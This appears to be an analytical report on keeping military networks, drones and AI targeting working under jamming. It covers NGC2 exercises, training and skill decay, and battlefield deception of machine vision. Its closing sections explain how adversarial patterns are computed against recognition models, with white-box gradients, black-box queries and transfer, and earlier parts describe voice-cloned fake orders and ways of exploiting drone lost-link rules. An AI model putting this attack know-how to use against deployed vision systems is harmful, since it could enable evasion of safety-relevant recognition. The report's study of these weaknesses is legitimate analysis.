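In a mesh that reroutes automatically, each radio keeps testing which neighbours it can reach and how long messages take. It uses the results to build a table of the best neighbour to send messages through for each destination. If a neighbour stops acknowledging messages, the radio removes it from the table and tries the next best. In Baran's simulations, stations making such local decisions could route traffic efficiently, so the network needs no control centre for an enemy to attack.

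A backup channel may carry much less data than the one it replaces. If a satellite link carrying 5 million bits a second fails and the radio replacing it carries 100,000, the network has to hold back video and send orders and positions first. The fastest channel may also be the easiest for an enemy to detect. According to *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2, wants commanders to decide for themselves whether to use satellites or 5G on a given day and to accept the risk.

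A unit with no communications path left can't reroute, so it needs its own copy of the data and models. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how NGC2 provides them. Some vehicles act as hubs, with computers that can run applications without the division's cloud, and tanks and other vehicles connect to the nearest hub. If a hub is destroyed, the vehicles connected to it probably lose their applications unless they can reach another one.

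Copies also diverge while the link is down. Suppose a squadron marks a launcher as destroyed at 10:40, and at 10:50 the division, working from another report, records the same launcher at a new position. When the link returns, the software has to reconcile the two records. It is safer to keep both and have a person decide between them than to use the simpler rule of keeping the latest, which isn't always correct. Clocks set by satellite navigation may also be wrong if an enemy has spoofed the signal.

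The U.S. Army tested both methods in an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, that ended on 6 February 2026, according to its *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026). Business Insider's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech* reports that NGC2 at first rerouted data around the jamming and kept working, so the Army had to disable some features to put the network under real strain.

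A cavalry squadron then lost its satellite links and its connection to the division's cloud. The soldiers fell back on radio, then found the simulated jammer and destroyed it with mortars. In Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026), the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, says that his unit could still track the battle internally and that data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions when the connection returned.

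This is fair evidence that a squadron can work for a time on local data, but much weaker evidence about a long battle. It rests on statements by the officers in charge rather than on counts of lost or late messages, and destroying one jammer ended the problem. Army engineers quoted by Feeney warn that a real enemy will have many jammers, so destroying the nearest will reduce the interference but not end it.

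Project Convergence, the desert exercise in July 2026, was a larger trial. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of what Axios calls connectivity issues. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. Jamming doesn't affect a whiteboard, but the map goes out of date unless someone keeps listening to the radio and redrawing it. Soldiers may also stop keeping these maps as they get used to the tablets, even though they will then depend on the tablets more.

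The lost connections may have been ordinary faults. Borgeson (2026) explains in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that a simulation team generated the messages of neighbouring divisions and a corps, and could increase the traffic as needed. But the team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, said the Army was still developing ways to simulate complex link failures. The simulated part of the exercise therefore tested the network's capacity better than its resistance to attack.

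### Dispersed command posts and named successors

A headquarters can be a central point as vulnerable as a switching station. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army ran its battles from large tents surrounded by generators and satellite dishes. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* cites an Army doctrine note that calls such sites "suicidal" against a modern enemy. Ellis's division still fought from three large posts in 2025, mainly because the dishes were there.

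By May 2026 its staff were working from small, mobile posts scattered across miles of open country, and planned together by text, voice and shared drawings on a screen. If the enemy destroys one post, the remaining posts connect through one another. One officer said his post took about 30 minutes to set up or pack. The general's armoured vehicle gives off much the same signals as any other unit's, so an enemy who detects it can't easily tell how important it is.

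Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research organisation, doubts that dispersal and movement are enough. If enemy drones can find and strike a target within seconds, a command post that needs half an hour to leave has little chance. He thinks hiding among buildings and going underground have worked best. The exercise did little to settle the question, because DefenseScoop's reporter saw one drone in two days, and none of the dozen or so units he visited said they had their own counter-drone weapons.

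Staff at scattered posts also need to know who is in charge if the commander dies or can't be reached. Armies name successors in order before the battle. On a digital network, the successor's account also needs the right permissions, stored on the local hub in case a distant administrator is out of reach. The Modern War Institute's card names in advance who may make some decisions. For example, only the division's commander or executive officer may order the artillery software back to an earlier, national-only setting.

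Handing over command is difficult when jamming cuts off a commander who is still alive. A deputy who takes over too soon may issue orders that conflict with the commander's, but waiting too long leaves nobody giving orders. A rule that the deputy takes over after a fixed time without contact removes the doubt about who should act, though it can't prevent both from giving orders for a while.

### Mission command for people and machines

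Baran's measure counted small groups of stations as lost once they were cut off from the main body. Mission command is meant to keep such groups useful. The commander tells subordinates the aim and lets them decide how to reach it, so they can act when out of contact.

An order to destroy a missile launcher by noon so that helicopters can cross a valley contains both a task and its purpose. If the launcher drives away, a company that has lost contact with its commander but knows the purpose can stay and watch the valley instead of chasing the launcher. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* concludes that the more likely communications are to fail, the greater a commander's duty to issue clear orders. An unclear order does less harm when a subordinate can call back and ask what it means.

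Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes applying the same idea to drones. In his example, a unit loads each reconnaissance drone with a list of areas to search and a ranked list of enemy systems to look for. If jamming cuts the link, the drone visits the areas in order, compares its camera images with the list of systems and calculates the coordinates of any match. It then flies back to where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until it can send its report and receive new instructions.

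Corbett argues that the necessary techniques exist but that no single military drone yet combines them. The plan also delays reports. If the drone finds a launcher 10 km beyond the point where it can report, and flies back at 60 km/h, the coordinates are at least ten minutes old when they arrive, which is recent enough to locate a bunker but not a moving launcher.

The comparison with mission command is also incomplete. The drone receives the tasks but can't really use the purpose behind them, so it would keep searching for the launcher after the helicopters had chosen another route. Corbett keeps to cases where this matters less. The drone in the example reports a target and doesn't attack it, though he acknowledges that others would probably use its coordinates to attack. US policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

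### What a drone does when it loses contact

Every drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses its control link, even if that rule is to crash. The crew normally sets the rule before launch, choosing from the manufacturer's built-in options within limits set by the commander. An enemy who works out the rule can exploit it.

| Response | Where it suits | How an enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
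| Return | Costly drones, or those carrying recorded images | Jamming alone ends the mission, and the drone may lead observers to its crew |
| Wait | Short gaps, such as a hill in the way | Continued jamming holds the drone in place as its battery drains |
| Continue | Fixed military targets far from civilians | A decoy can draw the attack, and nobody can correct it |
| Stop | Ground robots, or aircraft that might stray into others' paths | Jamming halts the machine where the enemy may capture it |

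Returning also requires the drone to know where home is. If it relies on satellite navigation, spoofing could send it somewhere else.

Crews can combine the responses. A drone 10 km from home that flies at 60 km/h needs ten minutes to get back. With 14 minutes of battery left, it can wait up to four minutes for the link before it must turn back. An enemy who knew this would only have to jam the link for just over four minutes to make it turn back, so it makes sense to vary the settings between flights.

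The best rule for a drone that loses its link depends on what the drone carries. An unarmed drone that continues its mission does little harm if it photographs the wrong road. If an armed drone continues, the last human decision about the attack comes before the link fails, perhaps many minutes before the explosion. A commander may reasonably allow this for a bridge that no civilian uses and forbid it over a town, but somebody has to decide before launch, with less information than the crew would have had on arrival.

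### The costs of backups

Decisions slow down as a unit works down its list of backup channels, and AI may make the slowdown worse. If a headquarters cuts its staff because Maven lets far fewer people do the targeting, it won't have enough people to do the same work by radio and paper. It would have to either strike far fewer targets or keep staff it doesn't need on a normal day.

Backup channels also require more radios, batteries, encryption keys and practice time. Bradley and Almanza want units to maintain and rehearse with their communications equipment every week, much as they already do with their vehicles. They add that knowledge of the older artillery systems is fading while the Army waits for replacements, so a unit may own a backup that few of its soldiers can operate.

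Each additional transmitter gives the enemy another signal to find. "Emissions equals target," McFarlane told his audience, and Bradley and Almanza warn that mesh radios and satellite terminals enlarge the area in which an enemy can detect a unit. Dispersal also increases transmissions, because officers who once talked across a table now have to use radios or other links. Commanders may not know how visible they are. An electronic warfare specialist in Ellis's division told DefenseScoop that he had no equipment to analyse the signals around his position.

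The most serious drawback is looser control over force. Suppose that at noon a division learns that a building on its target list is a school. It deletes the entry, but an artillery battery that lost contact at eleven still has the old list and permission to fire. The division could have made that permission expire after half an hour without contact. But an enemy could then stop the battery from firing at anything on the list, including valid targets such as launchers, by jamming its communications for half an hour.

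## The case for training people to fight when the AI fails

An artillery battery that loses contact with its division needs soldiers who notice, realise their target list may be out of date and know what to do next. Advocates of training argue that backup channels and local copies of data help only units that have practised using them. Units have to keep practising, because soldiers forget skills they don't use and enemies change their methods.

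The US Army accepted this in principle in December 2015, when its new chief of staff, General Mark Milley, told the commanders of its main training centres that troops must train under jamming as severe as the latest threat, according to Breaking Defense. Progress was slow. *Armor in a Space-Contested Environment* (Beemer, 2025) compares a 2018 Army handbook with the final reviews of all nine brigades that fought mock battles at the National Training Center in California in 2024. The recommendations were nearly identical. Units still neglected encryption, were careless about reporting interference and knew too little about threats to satellites.

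### Slower battles at the National Training Center

The centre covers an area of the Mojave Desert about the size of Rhode Island. Visiting brigades fight the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, a permanent opposing force that uses simulated ammunition but actually jams their radios. Its jamming equipment ranges from backpack units to copies of high-powered Russian systems.

Even so, the regiment can't silence a brigade completely, its officers said in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’*. Headquarters from battalion level upwards were getting a satellite radio that is particularly hard to jam, and smaller units can usually find a backup that works. But after switching, officers who are used to a coloured map that updates almost at once have to follow the battle through crackling radio calls or short text messages. Decisions take longer, and parts of the brigade attack without waiting for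 one another. Captain Ethan Christensen, a former commander of the squadron that does most of the jamming, said success generally meant getting the visitors to commit their forces "in a piecemeal fashion".

A simple model of battle by the engineer Frederick Lanchester helps to explain why delayed orders can do so much harm. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. Three companies that attack two equally good ones together will win with about 2.2 companies left (√(3² − 2²)). If the three attack one at a time, the defenders will destroy them all and have one company left (√(2² − 1² − 1² − 1²)). The model ignores cover and terrain, but it suggests that a delay of an hour or two in passing orders could reverse the result of a battle if it made companies attack separately.

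The regiment also feeds visitors false information. It trains voice-cloning software on online videos of their commanders' speeches and ceremonies, then uses the cloned voices to give fake orders. It uses AI to write false operational orders too. Colonel Kevin Black, then the regiment's commander, said these methods had worked in tests, although the article doesn't include the number of soldiers who obeyed. The regiment also intercepts video from the visitors' drones. Inexperienced operators leave their own coordinates on the display, so the regiment can aim a simulated strike at them.

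The regiment's own units have the same digital maps as the rest of the Army but try not to depend on them. They constantly send information over all four levels of their PACE plan, so losing one doesn't slow them down. Junior commanders at the front decide when to switch, without waiting for approval or for technical staff to repair the network. In many visiting brigades, combat officers don't understand how their communications fail, and signals soldiers don't know how the equipment fits into the battle plan.

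This method is only part of the reason for the regiment's success. At the time of the interviews, Captain Jake Thomas, who headed its information warfare section, had served there for seven years and averaged eight to ten simulated battles a year, or at least 56 in all. No ordinary brigade could get that much practice. The regiment also knows the ground and has far more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, though fewer armoured vehicles. Several of its officers describe the same slowdown in visiting units, so that finding is more reliable than any estimate of how much constant switching helps.

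### A brigade that prepared

In spring 2025 the Greywolf brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division returned to the centre ten months after a visit in which it had struggled to fight without satellites. This time its staff had asked for help beforehand. In December, instructors gave the brigade's senior staff a 90-minute session on the threats. In January, they jammed GPS during a night exercise at Fort Hood in Texas, but each run was so short that company leaders didn't notice. The instructors then changed the plan and switched on the jammers before the exercise began. They showed leaders what happened to their receivers and vehicle maps, and taught them to use a receiver app that helps find a jammer.

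Over ten days of mock battle in the desert, the opposing force interfered with the Greywolf brigade's radios, vehicle maps and GPS for 108 hours. Beemer rates how Greywolf maintained its communications as one of the best performances in several years. The brigade also located and destroyed jammers several times. Senior trainers generally check halfway through a visit whether jamming is preventing a brigade from meeting its other training aims, but with Greywolf they looked for ways to make the jamming harder to cope with.

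This evidence comes from one brigade, which Beemer, the centre's senior space officer, helped to train. The brigade's recent visit may also have helped. But the unsuccessful start in January shows that soldiers can work through real jamming and learn nothing from it if nobody has told them what to look for.

### Ivy Mass and the advantage of partial jamming

In May 2026 the Army tested NGC2 with the full 4th Infantry Division in Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes it as the Army's first combined use of jamming, cyberattack and interference with satellites and GPS against the network while units were manoeuvring. Eleven cyber red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, probed the network. A dozen high-powered jammers, including a large trailer-mounted one that imitates the most advanced known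 threat, disrupted real signals. US restrictions rule out real GPS jamming on this scale, so other devices reproduced its effects. Soldiers had to work out for themselves that they were being jammed, whereas exercise planners often just tell them.

Partial jamming helped the attackers more than total jamming. When soldiers knew the enemy was jamming them, they switched on their sensing equipment and looked for a way round the problem. When the network merely became slow or unreliable, they assumed something was broken and spent their time troubleshooting, and data failed to reach the people who needed it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said that a brigade in doubt about the cause won't go "all in on finding a solution". His troops also varied the jamming at random to add to the confusion.

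The soldiers' guess was reasonable given their experience. Suppose 95% of the connection problems a soldier has met were ordinary faults. If a partly jammed link looks just like a faulty one, guessing "fault" is right 95% of the time. In a war where jamming causes half the problems, the same guess is wrong half the time. Soldiers therefore need enough experience of jamming to change what they expect, and a quick way to check whether a link is jammed.

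Software could do some of the checking. Developers are working on NGC2 algorithms that look for patterns in the network and warn users when a disruption looks like jamming. The U.S. Army's *Next-gen navigation systems reach Army units* describes a vehicle navigation system that detected a threat to GPS during training. The soldiers then took what their captain called appropriate action. But an enemy who learned how much interference triggers such a warning could try to jam just below that level.

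Ivy Mass also suggested that units should spread out further than feels natural. The division could locate the opposing force's drones and jammers fairly accurately within a certain distance, so Brasher moved his busiest transmitters further away. He called the result "uncomfortably dispersed" and said that a commander who feels uneasy about the distances has probably got them about right. Leaders probably need to practise this too, since unease is a natural reason to pull units back together.

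These findings are officers' impressions rather than measurements. Breaking Defense doesn't report how often soldiers misread jamming or how much time they lost. Brasher admitted that his force was only moderately more experienced than the division, so a skilled enemy might have done more damage. Some of the problems lay in the equipment. A warrant officer in one brigade said its portable detection set couldn't assess jamming on certain frequencies without help from the division, and training wouldn't fix that. Still, Major General Ellis, the division's commander, thought much of the answer was tactical, such as moving to higher ground when interference starts.

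### Simulated jamming inside a cable

Live jamming can disrupt civilian phones and satellite services, so a unit normally has to arrange it with local and federal agencies. To avoid this, Army engineers at Ivy Mass also used the real-time network effects emulator (RNEE), a small, rugged box connected in line with a vehicle's communications equipment. The box acts on the data instead of the radio signal. A network emulator of this kind can delay messages, discard some or limit how many get through each second. Discarding every message has the same effect on the crew as total jamming, while discarding a third makes the connection unreliable in the way that misled soldiers during the exercise.

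The device transmits nothing, so it needs no clearance and doesn't affect anyone nearby. It can also repeat exactly the same conditions, which would let the Army compare two crews or two versions of the software. According to Feeney, it currently imitates the loss of low-orbit satellite links and of 4G and 5G networks. Its main drawback is that, with no jamming signal in the air, soldiers can't practise finding the jammer, and driving behind a hill won't improve the connection as it might in battle. They still need some exercises with real jammers.

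James Maxwell, a team leader at the centre that built the device, said that soldiers' reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. This is good evidence that the soldiers got far more practice than usual, but weaker evidence that they got better at recognising jamming, because there was much more of it to report and Maxwell had told vehicle commanders exactly what the device was doing. A more useful measure would be the share of attacks that soldiers identified correctly and how long they took to do so. The Army could collect these figures, since Borgeson reports that over 100 assessors recorded results at the follow-on exercise in July.

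Small devices also make it easier to train at a unit's own base. Brigadier General Michael Kalootian, who directs the Army's work on future command systems, said units shouldn't have to wait until they visit a training centre to face jamming. Captain Josiah Turner, a signals officer who had recently returned from advising on support for Ukraine, makes the same argument in DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*. He adds that the tests signals units must pass don't adequately check whether they can move quickly or keep a damaged network running. In June 2026 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Army would look into adding jamming to training ranges, and CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* puts the number at two.

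### What a training programme should contain

Crews can recognise an attack with a few quick checks. They can try another cable, switch to a spare radio and ask whether neighbouring vehicles have the same problem. A broken cable affects one vehicle wherever it goes, while jamming tends to affect several and may ease when they move. Detecting a cloned voice takes a different check, such as asking for a code that only the real commander can give. Because automation bias makes it easy to accept a wrong answer, instructors can also tamper with the AI itself, for instance by moving a launcher on the shared map.

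Switching systems takes preparation as well as drills. A secure radio or navigation receiver needs an encryption key, so Greywolf made every vehicle pass a checkpoint where a team confirmed that its keys were loaded, and the brigade's commander saw the results each day. A receiver without a key is much easier to spoof, but Beemer's claim that encryption is the single best way to counter ground-based jammers seems too strong, given how badly the Excalibur shell fared in Ukraine with encrypted GPS.

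Soldiers also need to navigate and plan by hand. Beemer's list includes map reading, compass work, hand-drawn map overlays, field telephones and runners. A staff that depends on Maven or NGC2 could have officers practise matching weapons to targets on paper, to find out how many targets they can handle in an hour. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in December the Army was putting new emphasis on such skills, a message its headline attributes to the leadership of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment. *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reports that two months earlier the same regiment was promoting "new basics" that included flying drones, stopping enemy drones and using ground robots. Both lists are sensible, but training on one leaves fewer days for the other.

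It is less certain that relying on technology weakens the older skills. An essay from the US Army War College's War Room (2026) gives the example of officers hunting drug plantations in Mexico, who increasingly navigate by GPS and may struggle to get back if the battery dies. The example is plausible, but it doesn't measure any loss of skill. Psychologists at the University of Texas at Arlington are planning a $200,000 Pentagon-funded study that will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) announced it in June as a yearlong project, so results are unlikely before mid-2027.

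Reports of interference are useful even when some of them are wrong. One reading from a direction finder gives only a line along which the jammer must lie, but the lines from two different places cross at its position. Greywolf's early reports were sometimes inaccurate, but its battalions kept sending them to brigade headquarters and to one another, which helped the brigade find jammers to attack.

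Finally, crews need retraining when their software changes. First Lieutenant R. Forrest Ansell Jr., who served with Turner, said that signals soldiers often arrive having learned systems the Army stopped using long ago. AI makes this worse because developers update it often. When NORDA Dynamics extended its guidance from 400 to 2,000 metres, a pilot with old habits would have kept flying by hand into the jammed area. A crew might also wrongly trust a new model in snow because the previous version could cope with it. A short drill after each update could show crews what has changed and where the new version fails. Command staffs need more time than crews do. Ellis told Military Times (2026) that his division would spend a year refining how it fights with NGC2.

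Soldiers also learn less if a contractor is always there to fix problems. In the latest test of NGC2, the Army kept vendors out of the training area. Even well-trained soldiers still can't fix some faults. Turner complained of radios that a soldier can physically repair but can't configure, because the manufacturer holds the software key.

### How often to practise

Research on forgetting gives a rough idea of how quickly people would lose the skills they need when the AI fails. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. At that rate of decline in accuracy, someone in the middle of a group of 100 freshly trained people would slip about three places in a month and 20 places in six and a half months. People lost half of the accuracy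 they had gained from training in six and a half months, and half of the speed in about 13 months.

If the loss continues at a steady rate, the figures work out as follows:

| Time without practice | Gain in accuracy lost | Gain in speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 46% |

The bottom row may overstate the loss of skill, because forgetting often slows with time. But *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an earlier review of 189 results, found that skill at mental tasks fades faster than skill at physical ones. Working out why a radio has gone quiet is mostly a mental task, and accuracy matters more than speed, so the accuracy column is the better guide.

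On these figures, a unit that practises only for its yearly visit to a training centre would lose most of its accuracy gains before the next one. This fits Beemer's observation that brigades that visited in consecutive years often repeated their mistakes, although she blames a lack of emphasis from commanders. Practising every three months would preserve about three-quarters of the gain. Bradley and Almanza recommend weekly sessions for communications equipment, which is more often than soldiers need just to remember the skills, but the sessions also reveal broken equipment and give newcomers a chance to learn.

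Units can practise more without adding courses. Beemer's advice is to "adapt, don't add", which means putting jamming into exercises that units already run. The jamming has to vary, because soldiers grow complacent when they can predict it. The enemy's other methods have to vary too, because they may change so fast that even soldiers who remember their training perfectly are unprepared. White (2026), in *How the Army’s training ‘crucible’ bases are changing*, reports that the number of drones in a single exercise at the Army's training centre in Germany rose from about 400 to almost 2,000 within a year. Before the increase, some units had arrived without any drones they knew how to use.

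### Drone operators who train for a day

Drone makers and many Ukrainian officers see AI as a way to save training time. Courses on a drone's autonomous functions take between 30 minutes and a day, which CSIS considers a major benefit because it lets far more people operate drones. It is clearly a major benefit for a country short of soldiers.

If the tracking software loses its target while the radio link still works, a skilled pilot can take over and finish the attack, but someone who has only learned to mark a target will probably lose the drone. If jamming has cut the link as well, neither can do anything. The short course also leaves out flying to the target, which pilots of many drones still have to do by hand.

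Manual skill may therefore seem to add little on an average day. Suppose anyone succeeds 75% of the time when the software works, but when it fails, a skilled pilot succeeds 40% of the time and a one-day operator never does. If the software works on nine flights out of ten, the one-day operator succeeds 67.5% of the time and the skilled pilot 71.5%. A commander could reasonably prefer ten one-day operators to one skilled pilot.

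But the failures won't be spread evenly. Fog or a new kind of camouflage could defeat the software along a whole stretch of front at once. The skilled pilots would then still hit 40% of their targets, while a unit of one-day operators would hit none until the weather cleared or the manufacturer retrained the model, so an enemy who knew this would have good reason to attack in fog.

Ukrainian drone schools avoid choosing between manual and AI-assisted flying to some extent, because they teach both. A unit with less time could give most operators a short course in AI-assisted flying and keep a few fully trained pilots for when the AI fails. Those pilots would have to keep flying by hand even when the software could fly for them, because people lose half the benefit of their training after about 11 months without practice in skills that, like flying, mix speed and accuracy.

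## Can an enemy deceive the AI in the field?

New camouflage can defeat the software in many drones at once, as fog can, but an enemy can use camouflage deliberately. Onboard autonomy removes much of a drone's weakness if defeating the software this way is hard, but only moves the weakness from the radio to the camera if it is easy.

An enemy could use ordinary decoys and camouflage. Unusual paint or added parts can make a real vehicle look unlike anything in the model's training images. With enough expertise, an enemy could also compute a pattern that exploits the model's errors, as researchers do to make adversarial examples. The armies in Ukraine use decoys and unusual paint, but most work on computed patterns has stayed in laboratories.

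### Decoys in Ukraine and the war with Iran

Most of the documented decoys were meant to fool people. War on the Rocks describes footage from early in the war of Russian tanks firing on mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv. The tanks had human crews, who might have shelled the trench even without the mannequins.

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a simpler trick from January 2025. His command post near Pokrovsk didn't know who held a certain trench, so he pretended on the radio to be inside it and called for help. Within two minutes, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys, and wants them to mislead the enemy's software as well as its commanders.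 Although claiming that this works would help his business, he calls the effect on software "my proposal, not an observed result".

Russia also sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones alongside its armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make the drone look like an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, and puts their price below $10,000 each. If a raid included 50 decoys and the defenders fired a $500,000 missile at each, they would spend $25 million to destroy at most $500,000 worth of drones. Using Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptors instead would reduce the cost to $125,000. The decoys work against radar, but Maurin doesn't separate mistakes by software from decisions by air-defence crews who didn't want to risk letting an armed drone through.

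The best-documented deception in the war with Iran was also meant to fool people. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026) that US warplanes parked in southern Israel before the attack to draw Iran's attention, while Israeli jets prepared to take off from a base in the north. Iran may have been watching through Chinese satellite images. The official didn't say whether software analysed those images or whether the trick worked.

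More recent decoys in Ukraine imitate several features of a target at once. In August 2026 the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta described a drone operator's screen on which only two of several apparent targets were real. The others were heat sources, false radio transmitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. On 2 December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Russian troops were leaving dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better hidden. An operator who finds the dummy may stop searching before finding the real weapon.

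Some decoys are now meant to fool software. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russian forces were putting mannequins in trenches. The Ukrainian news agency UNN describes entire false firing positions meant to distract drones that use machine vision. Neither report establishes that a drone autonomously attacked a mannequin.

CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition, because inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and human operators. But it also says AI can identify decoys and camouflaged targets by noticing small differences that people miss. Both can be true, since a model may recognise a familiar type of inflatable tank and miss a new one. CSIS does not report how often AI identifies decoys or how often they fool it.

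Ordinary decoys can fool a drone's human pilot too. Replacing the pilot with software increases that risk only if the software is easier to fool, and nobody seems to have published a battlefield comparison of the two. When a person chooses the target, a decoy has to fool that person first, but a drone that searches for targets on its own, like Russia's V2U, lacks that check.

### Striped lorries and bombers covered in tyres

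In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian lorries covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, even on their wheels. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the lorries to British warships of the First World War, whose bold patterns made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

The paint is meant to exploit the way a model learns. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* explains that models associate shape, texture, markings and colour with each type of target. Russian vehicles share a few standard colour schemes, so a model may come to treat plain green paint as a feature of lorries. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that the stripes push a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the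 training images. A model might give a green lorry a score of 0.9 and report anything above 0.6. If the stripes lower the score to 0.5, the model doesn't report the lorry and the drone flies past, even if "lorry" is still the model's best guess.

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft, covering bombers with old tyres from about August 2023. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Moore's statement is the strongest official support for the idea that an unfamiliar appearance can defeat a model. But Moore was making a general point about AI and data, and didn't describe any missile or drone that had missed because of the tyres.

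There are good reasons to doubt that the paint works. One Russian military blogger thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Branka Marijan points out that thermal cameras detect engine heat, which the stripes don't change. The stripes also make a lorry much easier for a person to spot. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

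The paint's effect also depends on the stage of the attack. The Russian blogger said it was meant to counter the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI in its final approach. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely to help earlier, while a drone is still searching. This seems right for drones whose pilot marks the target, because terminal guidance then has to follow one patch of the image, and bold stripes may make that patch easier to track.

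The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) said in July that remote operators still flew battlefield drones. This was true of most drones, but not all, so the paint had few chances to deceive the AI. The paint should matter more as drones take over the search for targets.

### How a computer finds a deceptive pattern

An adversarial example is calculated to confuse a model, whereas someone who paints stripes on a lorry is guessing at what will confuse it. A very simple model illustrates how much difference the calculation makes.

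Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports a lorry if the total is high enough. Half the weights are 0.01 and half are -0.01. The enemy can change each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01. But if the enemy knows the weights, it can darken every pixel with a positive weight and lighten every pixel with a negative one. Every change then lowers the total, by 1 altogether, which is a hundred times as much. A person might not see any difference in the picture.

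Real recognition models are far more complicated, but a computer can still work out which way to change each pixel. The attacker reverses the training process by keeping the model fixed and adjusting the image to increase the model's error.

On a battlefield, the enemy can't edit the drone's video. It has to put the pattern on the vehicle, without knowing where the drone will come from. A pattern that works perfectly from one angle is therefore of little use, and the search is for the pattern with the highest expected error:

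expected error = average of the model's error over many distances, angles and lighting conditions

The computer simulates the patterned vehicle in a large sample of such views and calculates the average error. It then makes the small change to the pattern that raises the average most, and repeats this until the average stops rising. A realistic search also has to account for mud and the limits of paint.

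Distance is a particular problem for an enemy trying to deceive the AI with a visual pattern. If a camera has 1,000 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 3.5 cm at 100 metres, and an 8-metre lorry is about 227 pixels long. At 1 km, each pixel covers 35 cm and the lorry is only 23 pixels long, so 10 cm details blur into their surroundings. A coarse pattern would still be visible, but the computer designing it would have far fewer points to adjust.

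### Why it matters who has the model

The calculation requires access to the model's internal numbers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, calls this white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and typically has to learn from its answers. An attacker who tested 10,000 pixels one at a time would need 10,000 queries to learn what a white-box attacker gets from a single calculation, although cleverer methods need fewer.

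An enemy in battle may learn even less, because the crew on the ground sees the drone attack the lorry or fly on but doesn't know whether the paint, the weather or a lost signal was responsible.

The alternative is to compute the pattern against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. This is called transfer. It sometimes works because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that hides the outline of the wheels from one model may hide it from another. Transfer is more likely when both developers started from the same open-source model, as is common in Ukraine, and less likely when the models differ in design, training images or type of camera. An enemy that recovers a working model from a crashed drone can compute the pattern against that model instead of a substitute.

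### Patch experiments since 2017

In a well-known experiment that the National Academies cite, researchers altered a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed limit sign. Others soon designed printed patches to hide people or vehicles from detectors. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on cameras from 2017 to 2026 and class 14 as physical, meaning the attacker alters something in the world instead of the image file. In eight of those 14, the researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to the model.

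Recent physical attacks in the list are no more realistic than the older ones. Only four of the 14 have "real-world data" as their source, and all four date from 2018 to 2021. The five published since 2024 used either a driving simulator or existing image collections. The list probably understates outdoor testing, because it gives only image collections for the stop-sign work, which also used real signs. It also leaves out any secret military research.

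But researchers have extended the attacks to more kinds of system. A 2025 attack targets a tracker, the kind of software that terminal guidance depends on, though only in a simulator. A 2026 attack uses image collections that include infrared images, so thermal cameras may not be a complete defence. Two earlier attacks on trackers used video filmed from drones but altered the video directly. None of this shows how often a printed pattern would make a diving drone miss.

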